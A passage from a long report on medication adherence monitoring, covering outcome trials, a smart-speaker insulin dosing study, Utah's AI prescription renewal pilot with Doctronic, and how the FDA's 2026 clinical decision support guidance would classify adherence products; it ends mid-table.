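Researchers testing such a dispenser would therefore need more than its log. Besides checking drug levels, they could count double doses, record how long each alert went unanswered, and unplug a few dispensers, with the families' agreement, to see how quickly anyone noticed.

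### Trials of whether monitoring improves health

Companies report large benefits from remote monitoring. Cadence cites a Mayo Clinic study in which its programme cut hospital admissions by 27% and costs by $1,302 per patient a year. The insurer Florida Blue credits Careology and its own care navigators with avoiding 40% of admissions. But patients who agree to wear devices and answer calls may be more motivated than those who don't. The figures also don't separate the effect of the data from the effect of regular contact with a nurse.

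Randomised trials have been less encouraging, particularly for adherence. In HeartStrong (Volpp and colleagues, 2017), 1,509 Americans who had recently had a heart attack received either usual care or electronic pill bottles with daily lottery prizes for taking their medicines. Patients with the bottles could also choose a friend or relative to be told about missed doses. After a year, the two groups did not differ significantly in deaths and hospital readmissions for vascular disease (hazard ratio 1.04, confidence interval 0.71 to 1.52). The interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit, but there was little reason to expect one because refill records showed no clear improvement in adherence.

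Two heart failure trials suggest that it may matter who receives the data. In BEAT-HF (Ong and colleagues, 2016), some patients leaving Californian hospitals received devices to measure their weight and blood pressure, along with phone calls from nurses. Among the trial's 1,437 patients, 50.8% of the monitored group and 49.2% of the others were readmitted within 180 days. In the German trial TIM-HF2 (Koehler and colleagues, 2018), similar data went from patients' homes to a centre staffed day and night by doctors and nurses. About 8 in 100 monitored patients died per year, compared with 11 in 100 under usual care.

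The night shift may not explain the German result, because the trials differed in other ways. The Californian patients had just left hospital, when the risk of returning is highest, and many of them did not use the equipment regularly. Both trials also monitored patients' physical condition, not whether they took their medicines. A doctor treating heart failure can tell from a sudden weight gain that fluid is building up and has some idea what to do next, but after a missed tablet the doctor still has to find out why the patient missed it.

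### Paying for results

CMS is also trying to pay for better health instead of minutes and days. In December 2025 it announced the ACCESS model, a voluntary ten-year test due to begin in July 2026. Organisations that join receive regular payments for managing conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. They can largely decide how to manage these conditions, but they earn the full amount only if enough of their patients reach a health target.

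The FDA announced a linked pilot called TEMPO the same month. Makers of selected digital devices for ACCESS patients can ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect and report data on how the devices perform. This could get useful devices to patients sooner, and data from ordinary homes are often more informative than data from a small study of volunteers. But some patients will use a device before the FDA has assessed how often it is wrong.

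Paying an organisation for results gives it a good reason to read its alerts, since data that nobody reads can't help lower a patient's blood pressure. It has a more mixed effect on adherence errors, as the two invented cases of Ruth, the patient with high blood pressure, show. In one case, under-reporting kept her from getting a drug she needed, so the organisation would count her as a failure and might start to question the app. In the other, she was given an unnecessary third drug because of over-reporting, but the organisation would count her as a success because her pressure still fell below the target.

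## Software that adjusts or renews a prescription: insulin dosing and Utah's renewal pilot

Most adherence monitoring ends with a message to a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do next. In two American projects, software has taken over part of that decision. A voice assistant tested at Stanford University adjusted patients' insulin doses at home, and since January 2026 a chatbot in Utah has assessed whether to renew patients' prescriptions. Doctors have checked the chatbot's decisions so far, but the plan is to phase out most of these checks. Both systems rely heavily on what patients report, and neither can detect whether a patient took a dose.

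### Insulin doses from a smart speaker

Many people with type 2 diabetes who need insulin start with one daily injection of a long-acting type, called basal insulin. The right dose varies widely, so clinicians start low and raise it in steps, guided by the patient's blood sugar before breakfast. They usually adjust the dose at appointments three to six months apart, and most patients end up on the wrong dose.

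In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested whether a smart speaker could speed up adjustments to basal insulin doses. They followed 32 adults from four Stanford clinics for eight weeks each. Half received an Amazon speaker with the researchers' dosing program. The other half had usual care, an online log for their insulin and blood sugar, and a speaker that reminded them to fill in the log.

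The AI handled only the conversation. Each patient's own clinician chose the starting dose, the target range for morning blood sugar and the instructions for changing the dose. Every day, the patient spent about two minutes telling the speaker their recent readings and insulin use, and it told them their next dose. Clinicians could see the data on a website.

| | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
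| Median time to reach the blood sugar target | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients at target at eight weeks | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average change in morning blood sugar | −46 mg/dL | +23 mg/dL |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin adherence, from patients' own reports | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of mildly low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The most likely explanation for the faster control is that the program changed doses more often. The size of the benefit is less certain. Blood sugar rose in the comparison group, which may have made the program look better than it would against good ordinary care.

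The adherence result is the weakest because someone who injected their insulin every day but ignored the online log would count as non-adherent. Adherence in the usual-care group averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, which suggests that some people logged nearly everything and others almost nothing. Talking to a speaker for two minutes may be easier than filling in a form. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish missed insulin from missed logging.

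No one in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, the most dangerous side effect of insulin. But 16 people used the program for eight weeks each, or about two and a half years of use in total, which is too little to show that severe episodes are rare.

### What the rule does with a wrong answer

An app tested at Singapore General Hospital used a similar kind of rule, which *Review of mobile applications for optimizing the follow-up care of patients* sets out in full:

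1. The patient starts with 10 units at bedtime and measures their blood sugar every morning.
2. Every three days, the app averages the last three readings.
3. If the average is above 180 mg/dL, the dose goes up by 4 units. If it is between 126 and 180, the dose goes up by 2.
4. If blood sugar is below 72, the dose goes down by 4 units.
5. The increases stop when the patient reaches the target range of 72 to 126, or a ceiling of 0.6 units per kilogram of body weight.

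At Stanford, clinicians could set a maximum dose for each patient, and the program had emergency instructions for very low and very high blood sugar. It cut the dose after each of the 11 mild lows without waiting for a clinician.

A rule like this can go wrong when a patient reports insulin they did not take. Suppose an 80 kg man has a morning reading of 190 without insulin, and each unit he injects lowers it by 3. He fears low blood sugar, so he injects half of every dose and tells the app he took all of it. The table shows the results of applying the Singapore rule to him and to a similar patient who injects the full dose.

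| | Injects the full dose | Injects half |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Prescribed 10 units, reading 160 | Prescribed 10 units, reading 175 |
| Day 18 | Prescribed 22 units, reading 124 | Prescribed 22 units, reading 157 |
| Day 51 | Prescribed 22 units, reading 124 | Prescribed 44 units, reading 124 |
| If he then injects everything prescribed | Reading 124 | Reading 58, too low |

By day 51, both men have the same healthy reading, but one is prescribed twice the insulin he needs. If a hospital nurse gives him all 44 units, his blood sugar could fall dangerously, much as Ruth's blood pressure did. The ceiling would not prevent this, because it is 48 units at his weight. For a 60 kg man, it would be 36 units, and the full dose would leave his blood sugar at a safe 82. The rule corrects the dose only after a low reading, so it would not prevent the first low.

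The Stanford program adjusted a dose only when blood sugar and reported insulin use met strict criteria. This should protect patients who report missing injections, since the program can hold their dose steady, but it doesn't protect those who don't report them. An insulin pen that records each injection would be a better check, though it would also count insulin that a patient dispensed but didn't inject.

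### Other trials, and voice agents that write their own replies

The evidence for automated dosing in general is stronger. In a trial by Bergenstal and colleagues (2019), 181 people with type 2 diabetes either used a device that adjusted their insulin doses or had them managed without it. After six months, HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months, had fallen by 1.0 percentage point with the device and 0.3 without it.

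*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in type 1 diabetes of a calculator that learned from each patient's past doses. Among the 33 people analysed, it did not improve blood sugar compared with an ordinary calculator. They accepted 78.7% of its mealtime suggestions and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, which limited its chance to improve their doses.

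We can't infer much from these results about voice agents built on large language models, which compose their own replies. Nayak and colleagues thought such models could make dosing assistants more engaging. The models would probably cope better with a patient who answers "I think it was 140, or maybe that was yesterday", but they could also record the wrong number or confidently state the wrong dose. The safest design is probably one in which the language model holds the conversation, a fixed rule calculates the dose, and the patient confirms each number. A trial should then count how often the recorded numbers differ from what patients said, and it should include patients with strong accents or poor hearing. The Stanford trial enrolled only English speakers.

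A US government research agency has started a programme to build AI agents that help manage heart disease, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### Utah's renewal pilot

Doctronic, an American company, runs a medical chatbot and sells video appointments with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the state's pilot with the company the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. A 2024 law lets Utah temporarily suspend some rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's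 terms. Despite its title, both sides signed it in October 2025.

The chatbot can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and tablets for diabetes and high blood pressure. It excluded controlled substances, injections (including insulin), short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

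That last exclusion covers less than its wording suggests. The list still includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state office says kidney tests are relevant to metformin and lists thyroid tests among the results that can inform a renewal.

A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or its label.
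2. The software checks that the name matches and reads the drug and dose.
3. It looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
4. The chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and tests, and whether the drug is working.
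5. It recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor's review.

The agreement's eight topics for the conversation do not include missed doses. They might come up when the chatbot confirms how often the patient takes the drug, or when gaps appear in the dispensing record. But Ruth could collect every refill on time, leaving no gaps. If the chatbot asked whether her three blood-pressure drugs were working, she could truthfully answer that her last reading was 138. Little in her answer or her refill record would suggest that she needed only two.

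### Who checks, and who is responsible

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. In the third phase, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors review a 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to review every renewal.

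These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. With 1,250 patients and the same result, that limit would fall to about 0.24%. In the third phase, each dangerous renewal would have at least a 90% chance of being left out of the monthly sample.

Doctronic must send the state monthly reports on how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". This could miss many harms, because a patient with a bad reaction would probably go to their usual doctor or a hospital. The usual doctor may not know about the renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to the patient to tell the original prescriber, though it does send its renewals to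 Surescripts (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

The waiver protects Doctronic from the state's licensing regulator as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It also protects doctors whose names appear on AI renewals if they have no contact with the patient. Patients keep their full right to sue the company, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state bodies involved.

In May 2026, the state office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service, which included a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, lists new terms to clarify liability among the improvements to the pilot.

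Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says the courts have not settled who is liable for AI mistakes, mainly because few people have brought such cases. The first patient seriously injured by such a mistake could face a long case.

### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

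| | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, wanted more information first |
| AI passed the case to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, thought the AI was too cautious |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, but a more useful measure is how many doubtful requests it missed. The table shows that the reviewing doctors judged that about 258 requests needed more than a routine renewal. The AI would have renewed 65 of them, or one in four.

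A second doctor then reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Counting only the renewals that neither doctor approved, the AI missed about one doubtful request in ten. But this review could only raise the agreement rate, because it left out the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, and a second doctor might have objected to some of those.

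According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Because doctors disagree with each other, their own rate of agreement is a fair standard for judging a routine decision. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine or falsely claimed to take every tablet, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. The American College of Physicians argued to Utah's licensing board that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

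About three months after the launch, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. In cases where its system and doctors disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

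### The case for automatic renewal

Some patients miss doses only because their prescription has run out. They may wait weeks for an appointment, live far from a clinic or, like about 22% of adults in Utah, have no regular doctor. A chatbot that can renew a prescription for blood-pressure tablets in minutes, at night and in several languages would help these people. Most of the drugs on the list are fairly low risk.

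The size of the benefit is harder to estimate. The state's memorandum cites about 125,000 American deaths a year associated with non-adherence. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the medicine. Faster renewals won't help those people or people who stop taking a medicine because of side effects.

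The pilot will also need a good measure of adherence. If the state uses refill records, automatic renewal should make adherence look better even if patients don't take the extra tablets. Drug levels or blood-pressure readings from a sample of patients would be more convincing, especially if the state compared them with results from similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than people imagine, so it would be odd to hold the chatbot to a much higher standard. Doctors approve batches of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. But the emergency refill is a stopgap, whereas the chatbot can supply someone for months. Even according to the memorandum, missing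 test results and blood-pressure trends matter most in long-term conditions.

### Objections and what the state changed

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust a dose, spot a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and that patients who skip this reassessment can stay on poor treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also objected to treating renewal as a low-risk administrative task.

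The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asks about side effects and interactions at every renewal, and that a doctor was still approving each one. This is a good answer for the first phase but much less reassuring about the third, when most patients would get their medicine without a doctor reviewing the request. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

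The critics got some changes. In its May memorandum, the state office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the slides show that one drug has been removed from the list. For the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. These patients would also need a doctor's visit after about three months and up-to-date laboratory results.

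The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they refuse both. It did not require the company to obtain each patient's record. Such a requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who may benefit most from the service. But these people are also less likely to have had recent tests, so the chatbot would have the least information about some of the patients who most need a check-up.

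In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello acknowledges the problems with access but warns more broadly of "scope creep", in which a modest use of AI opens the way to larger ones that get less scrutiny. Pavelle has already said that Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs once the system has proved safe.

### Where the pilot stands

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal. The agreement was due to last 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

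In April, Utah gave a second company, Legion Health, permission to renew some psychiatric medicines. In October the state approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have advanced bills to license autonomous AI healthcare providers, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

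A state waiver cannot settle questions of federal law, and Public Citizen points out that it is unclear whether the "practitioner" who prescribes a drug can be a machine. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Whether such software counts as a medical device is a separate question.

### A fixed rule and a model's judgement

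The insulin program seems riskier than Utah's renewal pilot because it changed the dose of a drug that can kill within hours, but in some ways its mistakes were easier to contain.

| | Stanford insulin program | Utah renewal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The patient's own clinician | Doctronic and the state |
| What it can do | Raise or lower one drug within those limits | Continue any drug on the list at the same dose |
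| Same answers, same decision? | Always | Not guaranteed |
| First sign of a mistake | Often the next morning's blood sugar | Possibly nothing for months |
| What the usual clinician sees | The patient's daily data | No alert, only an updated medication history |

The quick feedback in insulin dosing matters most. A patient on too much insulin will usually see a low glucose reading within days, and the dosing rule will cut the dose, but a patient who should have stopped a blood-pressure drug may feel fine until they faint. The next renewal may also miss the problem, because it will depend on much the same questions.

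A fixed rule is also easier to test, because researchers can run every plausible combination of readings through it before any patient uses it. They can't do this with a chatbot, because patients can describe the same symptom in endless ways. But the insulin rule would ignore a patient who mentioned feeling confused every afternoon, unless someone had written an instruction for that. A good chatbot could ask a follow-up question and call a doctor.

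Utah's proposed questions for patients on anticoagulants combine the two approaches, because a chatbot talks with the patient but a fixed rule determines when a doctor must get involved. The state could do the same for blood-pressure drugs by requiring a recent home-cuff reading and asking about missed tablets. A low reading or several missed tablets would then send the request to a doctor.

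## When decision support is a medical device: the FDA's 2026 guidance applied

US law may treat one program as a medical device and another as ordinary software, even if both give a doctor the same adherence result. The classification depends largely on what data the program uses, who receives its output and whether that person can check it. The maker of a device may have to show the FDA that it works safely before selling it, which the maker of ordinary software doesn't have to do.

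### What Congress exempted

In the United States, a product, including software, is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists the five kinds of software the Act removed: administrative tools for healthcare facilities, lifestyle apps unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, tools that store, transfer or display data, and some clinical decision support (CDS).

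CDS is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the table. The examples come from the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how the agency interprets the law.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example that meets it | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors | Uses a single blood-pressure result | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
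| Medical information | It works with information used in patient care, or with sources such as clinical guidelines | Uses a diagnosis and a potassium result | Bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can verify |
| Recommendations to a clinician | It gives a health professional options without directing or replacing their judgement | Lists suitable cholesterol drugs for a doctor | Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient |
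| Independent review | The professional can check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software | Shows how a patient's details match a treatment guideline | Ranks depression treatments without identifying the most relevant studies |

The FDA first finalized the guidance in 2022, after drafts in 2017 and 2019. It issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The guidance sets out the FDA's current thinking but does not bind the agency or companies. The four criteria are law, and only Congress can change them.

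The FDA defines a health professional as anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care, including nurses and pharmacists. A clinic might have unlicensed staff phone patients who miss doses. Adherence software that tells those staff what to do might fail the recommendation criterion, even if it would pass when a nurse used it.

Many of the FDA's examples involve medicines. Software that warns a doctor about a drug interaction, or about low potassium when the doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin, can be exempt if the doctor can check the basis for the warning. But software that estimates a patient's risk of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, because it gives a specific instruction for an urgent decision. None of the examples covers whether a patient takes a medicine, so applying the guidance to adherence software requires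 some inference.

### What changed from 2022

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software was exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it gave doctors a list of options. Software that gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease counted as a device. Requiring a list was awkward when only one option made medical sense. According to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had stifled innovation by adding limits that were not in the law.

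The FDA is now more lenient. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other three criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another is software that estimates the risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

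Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA can withdraw its leniency later, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They find it unclear why the agency did not decide that a single recommendation can meet the criterion. Covington adds that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so companies have to judge for themselves when a doctor has only one reasonable option.

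In 2022, the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the recommendation criterion. It now considers urgency mainly under independent review, because a clinician in a hurry may not have time to check the software's reasoning. Covington thinks the change makes little practical difference, and notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The FDA gave some hints at an online town hall in March, transcribed as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Deoras said that software predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours fails the independent-review criterion, but that not every 24-hour prediction does. An alert can be exempt if it gives the clinician enough time to consider its basis. Deoras added that a tool built on a large language model can meet the criterion if it lets a clinician review the basis for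 its recommendations.

### Criticism from both directions

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review criterion. It argues that people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they must act urgently, and cites one source, a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings for an American aeronautics conference. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that this paper predates the widespread use of smartphones, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time.

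One old aeronautics paper is weak support for a policy that affects so much medical software, but newer medical evidence supports the FDA's concern about automation bias. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did far worse when they saw a wrong suggestion. This suggests that if the FDA has made a mistake, it is to associate automation bias too closely with urgency. Ruth, the invented patient with high blood pressure, received an unnecessary third drug at a routine appointment. Her doctor had plenty of time to ask about missed tablets but saw no reason to.

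Others worry that the FDA now exempts too much. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome several of the changes but question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores can harm patients if they aren't properly validated. The FDA made the changes without asking for public comment. On the same day, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). The CDS guidance still refers developers to the international document on which the withdrawn guidance was based.

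For adherence software, the worry about leniency seems more serious. The FDA's policy focuses on urgent tools, such as sepsis alarms, whose mistakes may become obvious within hours, but adherence data mostly influence slower decisions, where a mistake can go unnoticed for months.

### Four adherence products

The table applies the criteria to four kinds of product. The results are inferences from the guidance, and the FDA has not ruled on any of them.

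| Product | No images or signals | Medical information | Recommendations to a clinician | Independent review | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that judges a swallowing video | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Depends on whether the clinician can see the video | Device |
| Refill-based risk score for a doctor | Passes | Passes if its inputs are well accepted | Fails, because it gives a single answer | Passes if the doctor can see how it works | Device, but probably under enforcement discretion |
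| App that advises the patient | Depends on its data | Depends on its data | Fails | Fails if no clinician is involved | Device, though other policies may spare simple apps |
| Adherence summary in the record | Passes if it only uses finished results | Passes | Makes no recommendation | Nothing to review | Probably not a device |

#### A swallowing video

AiCure's app and VARP, the program in Shenzhen, both analyse recordings of patients taking pills. The FDA's definition of a medical image includes scans, any other image taken for a medical purpose, and images taken for other reasons if software later analyses them for a medical purpose. A company therefore couldn't avoid the definition by using an ordinary phone camera.

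Software that fails this one criterion loses the exemption, even if a nurse checks the video. Enforcement discretion would not cover it either, because that applies only to software that meets the other three criteria.

A company could still argue that its software is not a medical device, because confirming that a trial volunteer swallowed a capsule is not obviously diagnosis or treatment. That argument weakens if a clinic uses the result to decide whether a patient needs another drug. An app may also have some parts that are devices and others that are not. The FDA says software using body measurements only to identify someone, such as a retinal scan at a secure building, is not a device. AiCure's facial recognition might fall under this exclusion on its own, but its swallowing check would not.

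The model that infers antidepressant use from breathing would probably fail too. The FDA lists software that analyses breathing patterns from a sleep apnoea monitor to diagnose a condition as a device. A consumer sleep tracker might avoid regulation under the FDA's separate policy on wellness products, which the agency also loosened on 6 January. But Gonzalez and Newberger quote a condition that such a product must not prompt or guide specific clinical action. A message telling a psychiatrist that a patient seems to have stopped sertraline would break that condition.

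#### A refill-based risk score

A program that calculates a patient's risk of non-adherence from pharmacy records has a much better chance of not being classed as a medical device. Refill dates are not images or body signals, and doctors and pharmacists discuss them routinely. The score might fail the medical-information criterion if it used unusual inputs. For example, the Indian model for tuberculosis patients relied heavily on whether a patient's bank details were on file. An American company that wanted to use a similar input would need accepted evidence that it was relevant to patient care.

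A single score is a specific output, so it fails the recommendation criterion. Deoras said at the town hall that the FDA intends to use enforcement discretion for a single risk score if it is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA expressly accepts lists of follow-up options, so a company could avoid this uncertainty by giving the doctor a list of next steps instead, such as phoning the patient, asking about side effects or ordering a urine test.

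Independent review is probably the hardest criterion to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, its general method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. The software should also show the doctor when information about a patient is missing. For a refill score, this could include medicines the patient received during a hospital stay or bought without using insurance.

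One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. The FDA counts it as a device because doctors cannot see which information it uses, whether its developers tested it on separate data or what influenced a particular recommendation. An adherence score shown as "82, high risk" with no explanation would have the same problem, however many patients its developers had studied.

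Urgency could also affect whether the software counts as a medical device. AiCure's model can predict whether a patient will lapse the next day. If a nurse has all afternoon to review the patient's recent record and call the patient, the prediction might fall outside the definition of a medical device. It might not if the patient takes an anticoagulant and the software prompts the nurse to act within minutes.

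#### An app that advises the patient

The FDA states that software making recommendations to patients or carers, rather than health professionals, meets the definition of a device. This applies even if the advice is simple and well explained. An app that detects that a patient missed yesterday's tablet and advises them to take it now would be a device, while software showing the same advice to a pharmacist might be exempt.

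The rule also affects family alerts. A dispenser that alerts Walter's daughter when he has not lifted the cup is giving her information. An alert to have him take the tablets immediately is a recommendation to a carer, so the FDA would probably consider that function a device. This seems sensible, given the risk of a double dose.

DOT Diary, the app that recorded doses of HIV-prevention pills, is harder to classify. Its home screen showed each man an estimate of how well protected he was, without necessarily telling him what to do. But he could use the estimate to decide whether he needed a condom, and the app sometimes overestimated his protection. A company selling such a feature to patients would be wise to ask the FDA about it before launch.

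Under its policy on mobile medical apps, the FDA generally does not enforce device requirements for apps that simply remind patients to follow a dosing schedule their doctor has already set. Covington notes that early drafts of the CDS guidance also proposed leniency for some patient-facing decision support, but the FDA dropped the idea in 2022 and did not bring it back in 2026. Instead, the agency refers developers to its other policies, including the one on mobile medical apps.

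Covington also points out that the CDS guidance does not address AI-generated prescription renewals. A chatbot that prepared a renewal for a doctor to check might meet the criteria, but it would be hard to describe a chatbot as supporting a clinician's decision if it renewed the prescription without a doctor's review, as Utah's waiver would eventually allow in most cases.

#### A summary in the record

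The adherence summary is the least regulated of the four products, although it may have the most influence on a doctor. Under the 2016 law, software that only stores or displays information can be exempt without meeting the CDS criteria. The FDA also lists patient data reports and summaries among its examples of exempt decision support. An "adherence 92%" line in Ruth's chart would therefore probably not make the record software a device.

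The app that produced the 92% could still be a medical device. The FDA generally lets clinical decision support software treat results from a medical device as medical information, provided the software uses them in line with the device's labelling. So a video app might need FDA review, while the record that displays its result and the program that uses the result to suggest a drug might not. If the app's label warned that the percentage included doses reported with a button, that warning could easily be missing from the record and the drug suggestion.

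One of the FDA's examples is a better model. The software uses the average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to give the doctor a list of follow-up options. It also shows when the steps were measured, how many days have no data and whether the daily counts vary a lot. A similar display for Ruth would read "30 doses seen on camera, 16 reported by the patient, 4 not recorded". Her doctor could then see why 92% was doubtful. But the FDA recommends this kind of detail for software that makes recommendations, which a plain summary does not do.

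The step example also suggests that daily dose logs could be acceptable inputs. The FDA counts glucose readings every 30 minutes and hourly oxygen readings as patterns, which fail the first criterion, but it accepts a daily average of steps. A bottle cap's log with one entry a day seems closer to the daily step average. But the FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements, so a company could not be certain that such a log would be accepted.

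If software used Ruth's summary to recommend a third blood-pressure drug, the single-recommendation policy might not apply, because her doctor would have other reasonable options, such as asking about missed tablets or measuring her blood pressure again. A list that included those options would fit the guidance better and be safer for Ruth.

### Device classes that already exist

The FDA sorts devices into classes I to III, with class III for the highest risks. Two class II categories already cover products that monitor medicine-taking. Makers of class II devices usually have to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and may also have to meet special requirements for that type of device.

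#### Ingestible sensors

The sensor in Abilify MyCite is what US regulations call an ingestible event marker. The federal code's entry *Ingestible event marker* (eCFR, 2013) defines it as a prescription device that records the time of "patient-logged events". The sensor sends its serial number to a recorder outside the body, which saves the date and time of ingestion.

Manufacturers have to show that the sensor is non-toxic, leaves the body properly and works with other electronic equipment nearby. They must also test its performance in people, including how well it records events. The label has to summarise these tests and state how many sensors a patient can safely swallow in a day.

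The regulation requires "reasonable assurance" that the device works but does not set a minimum detection rate. The label's test summary could help a doctor judge how many taken doses the device is likely to miss, but only if it included results from patients' homes as well as supervised tests.

#### Dispensers

The other category is the remote medication management system. It stores a patient's medicines, lets a health professional set the schedule remotely, alerts the patient when a dose is due, releases the dose into a tray and keeps a history. Walter's dispenser would probably fit this category if a nurse could change its schedule remotely.

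The FDA's *Remote Medication Management System* (2007) recommends bench tests that simulate three years of use. The machine should read the manufacturer's or pharmacist's label, reject any medicine that it cannot identify or that has expired, and confirm that it has released the right dose. The FDA assigns the software its highest level of concern, "major", because a defect could cause a patient to miss a necessary medicine or take the wrong one.

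These requirements would prevent some of the errors in Walter's case but not others.

| Problem | Relevant recommendation | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A relative loads the wrong tablets | The machine identifies each medicine from its label | The label on the packet is itself wrong |
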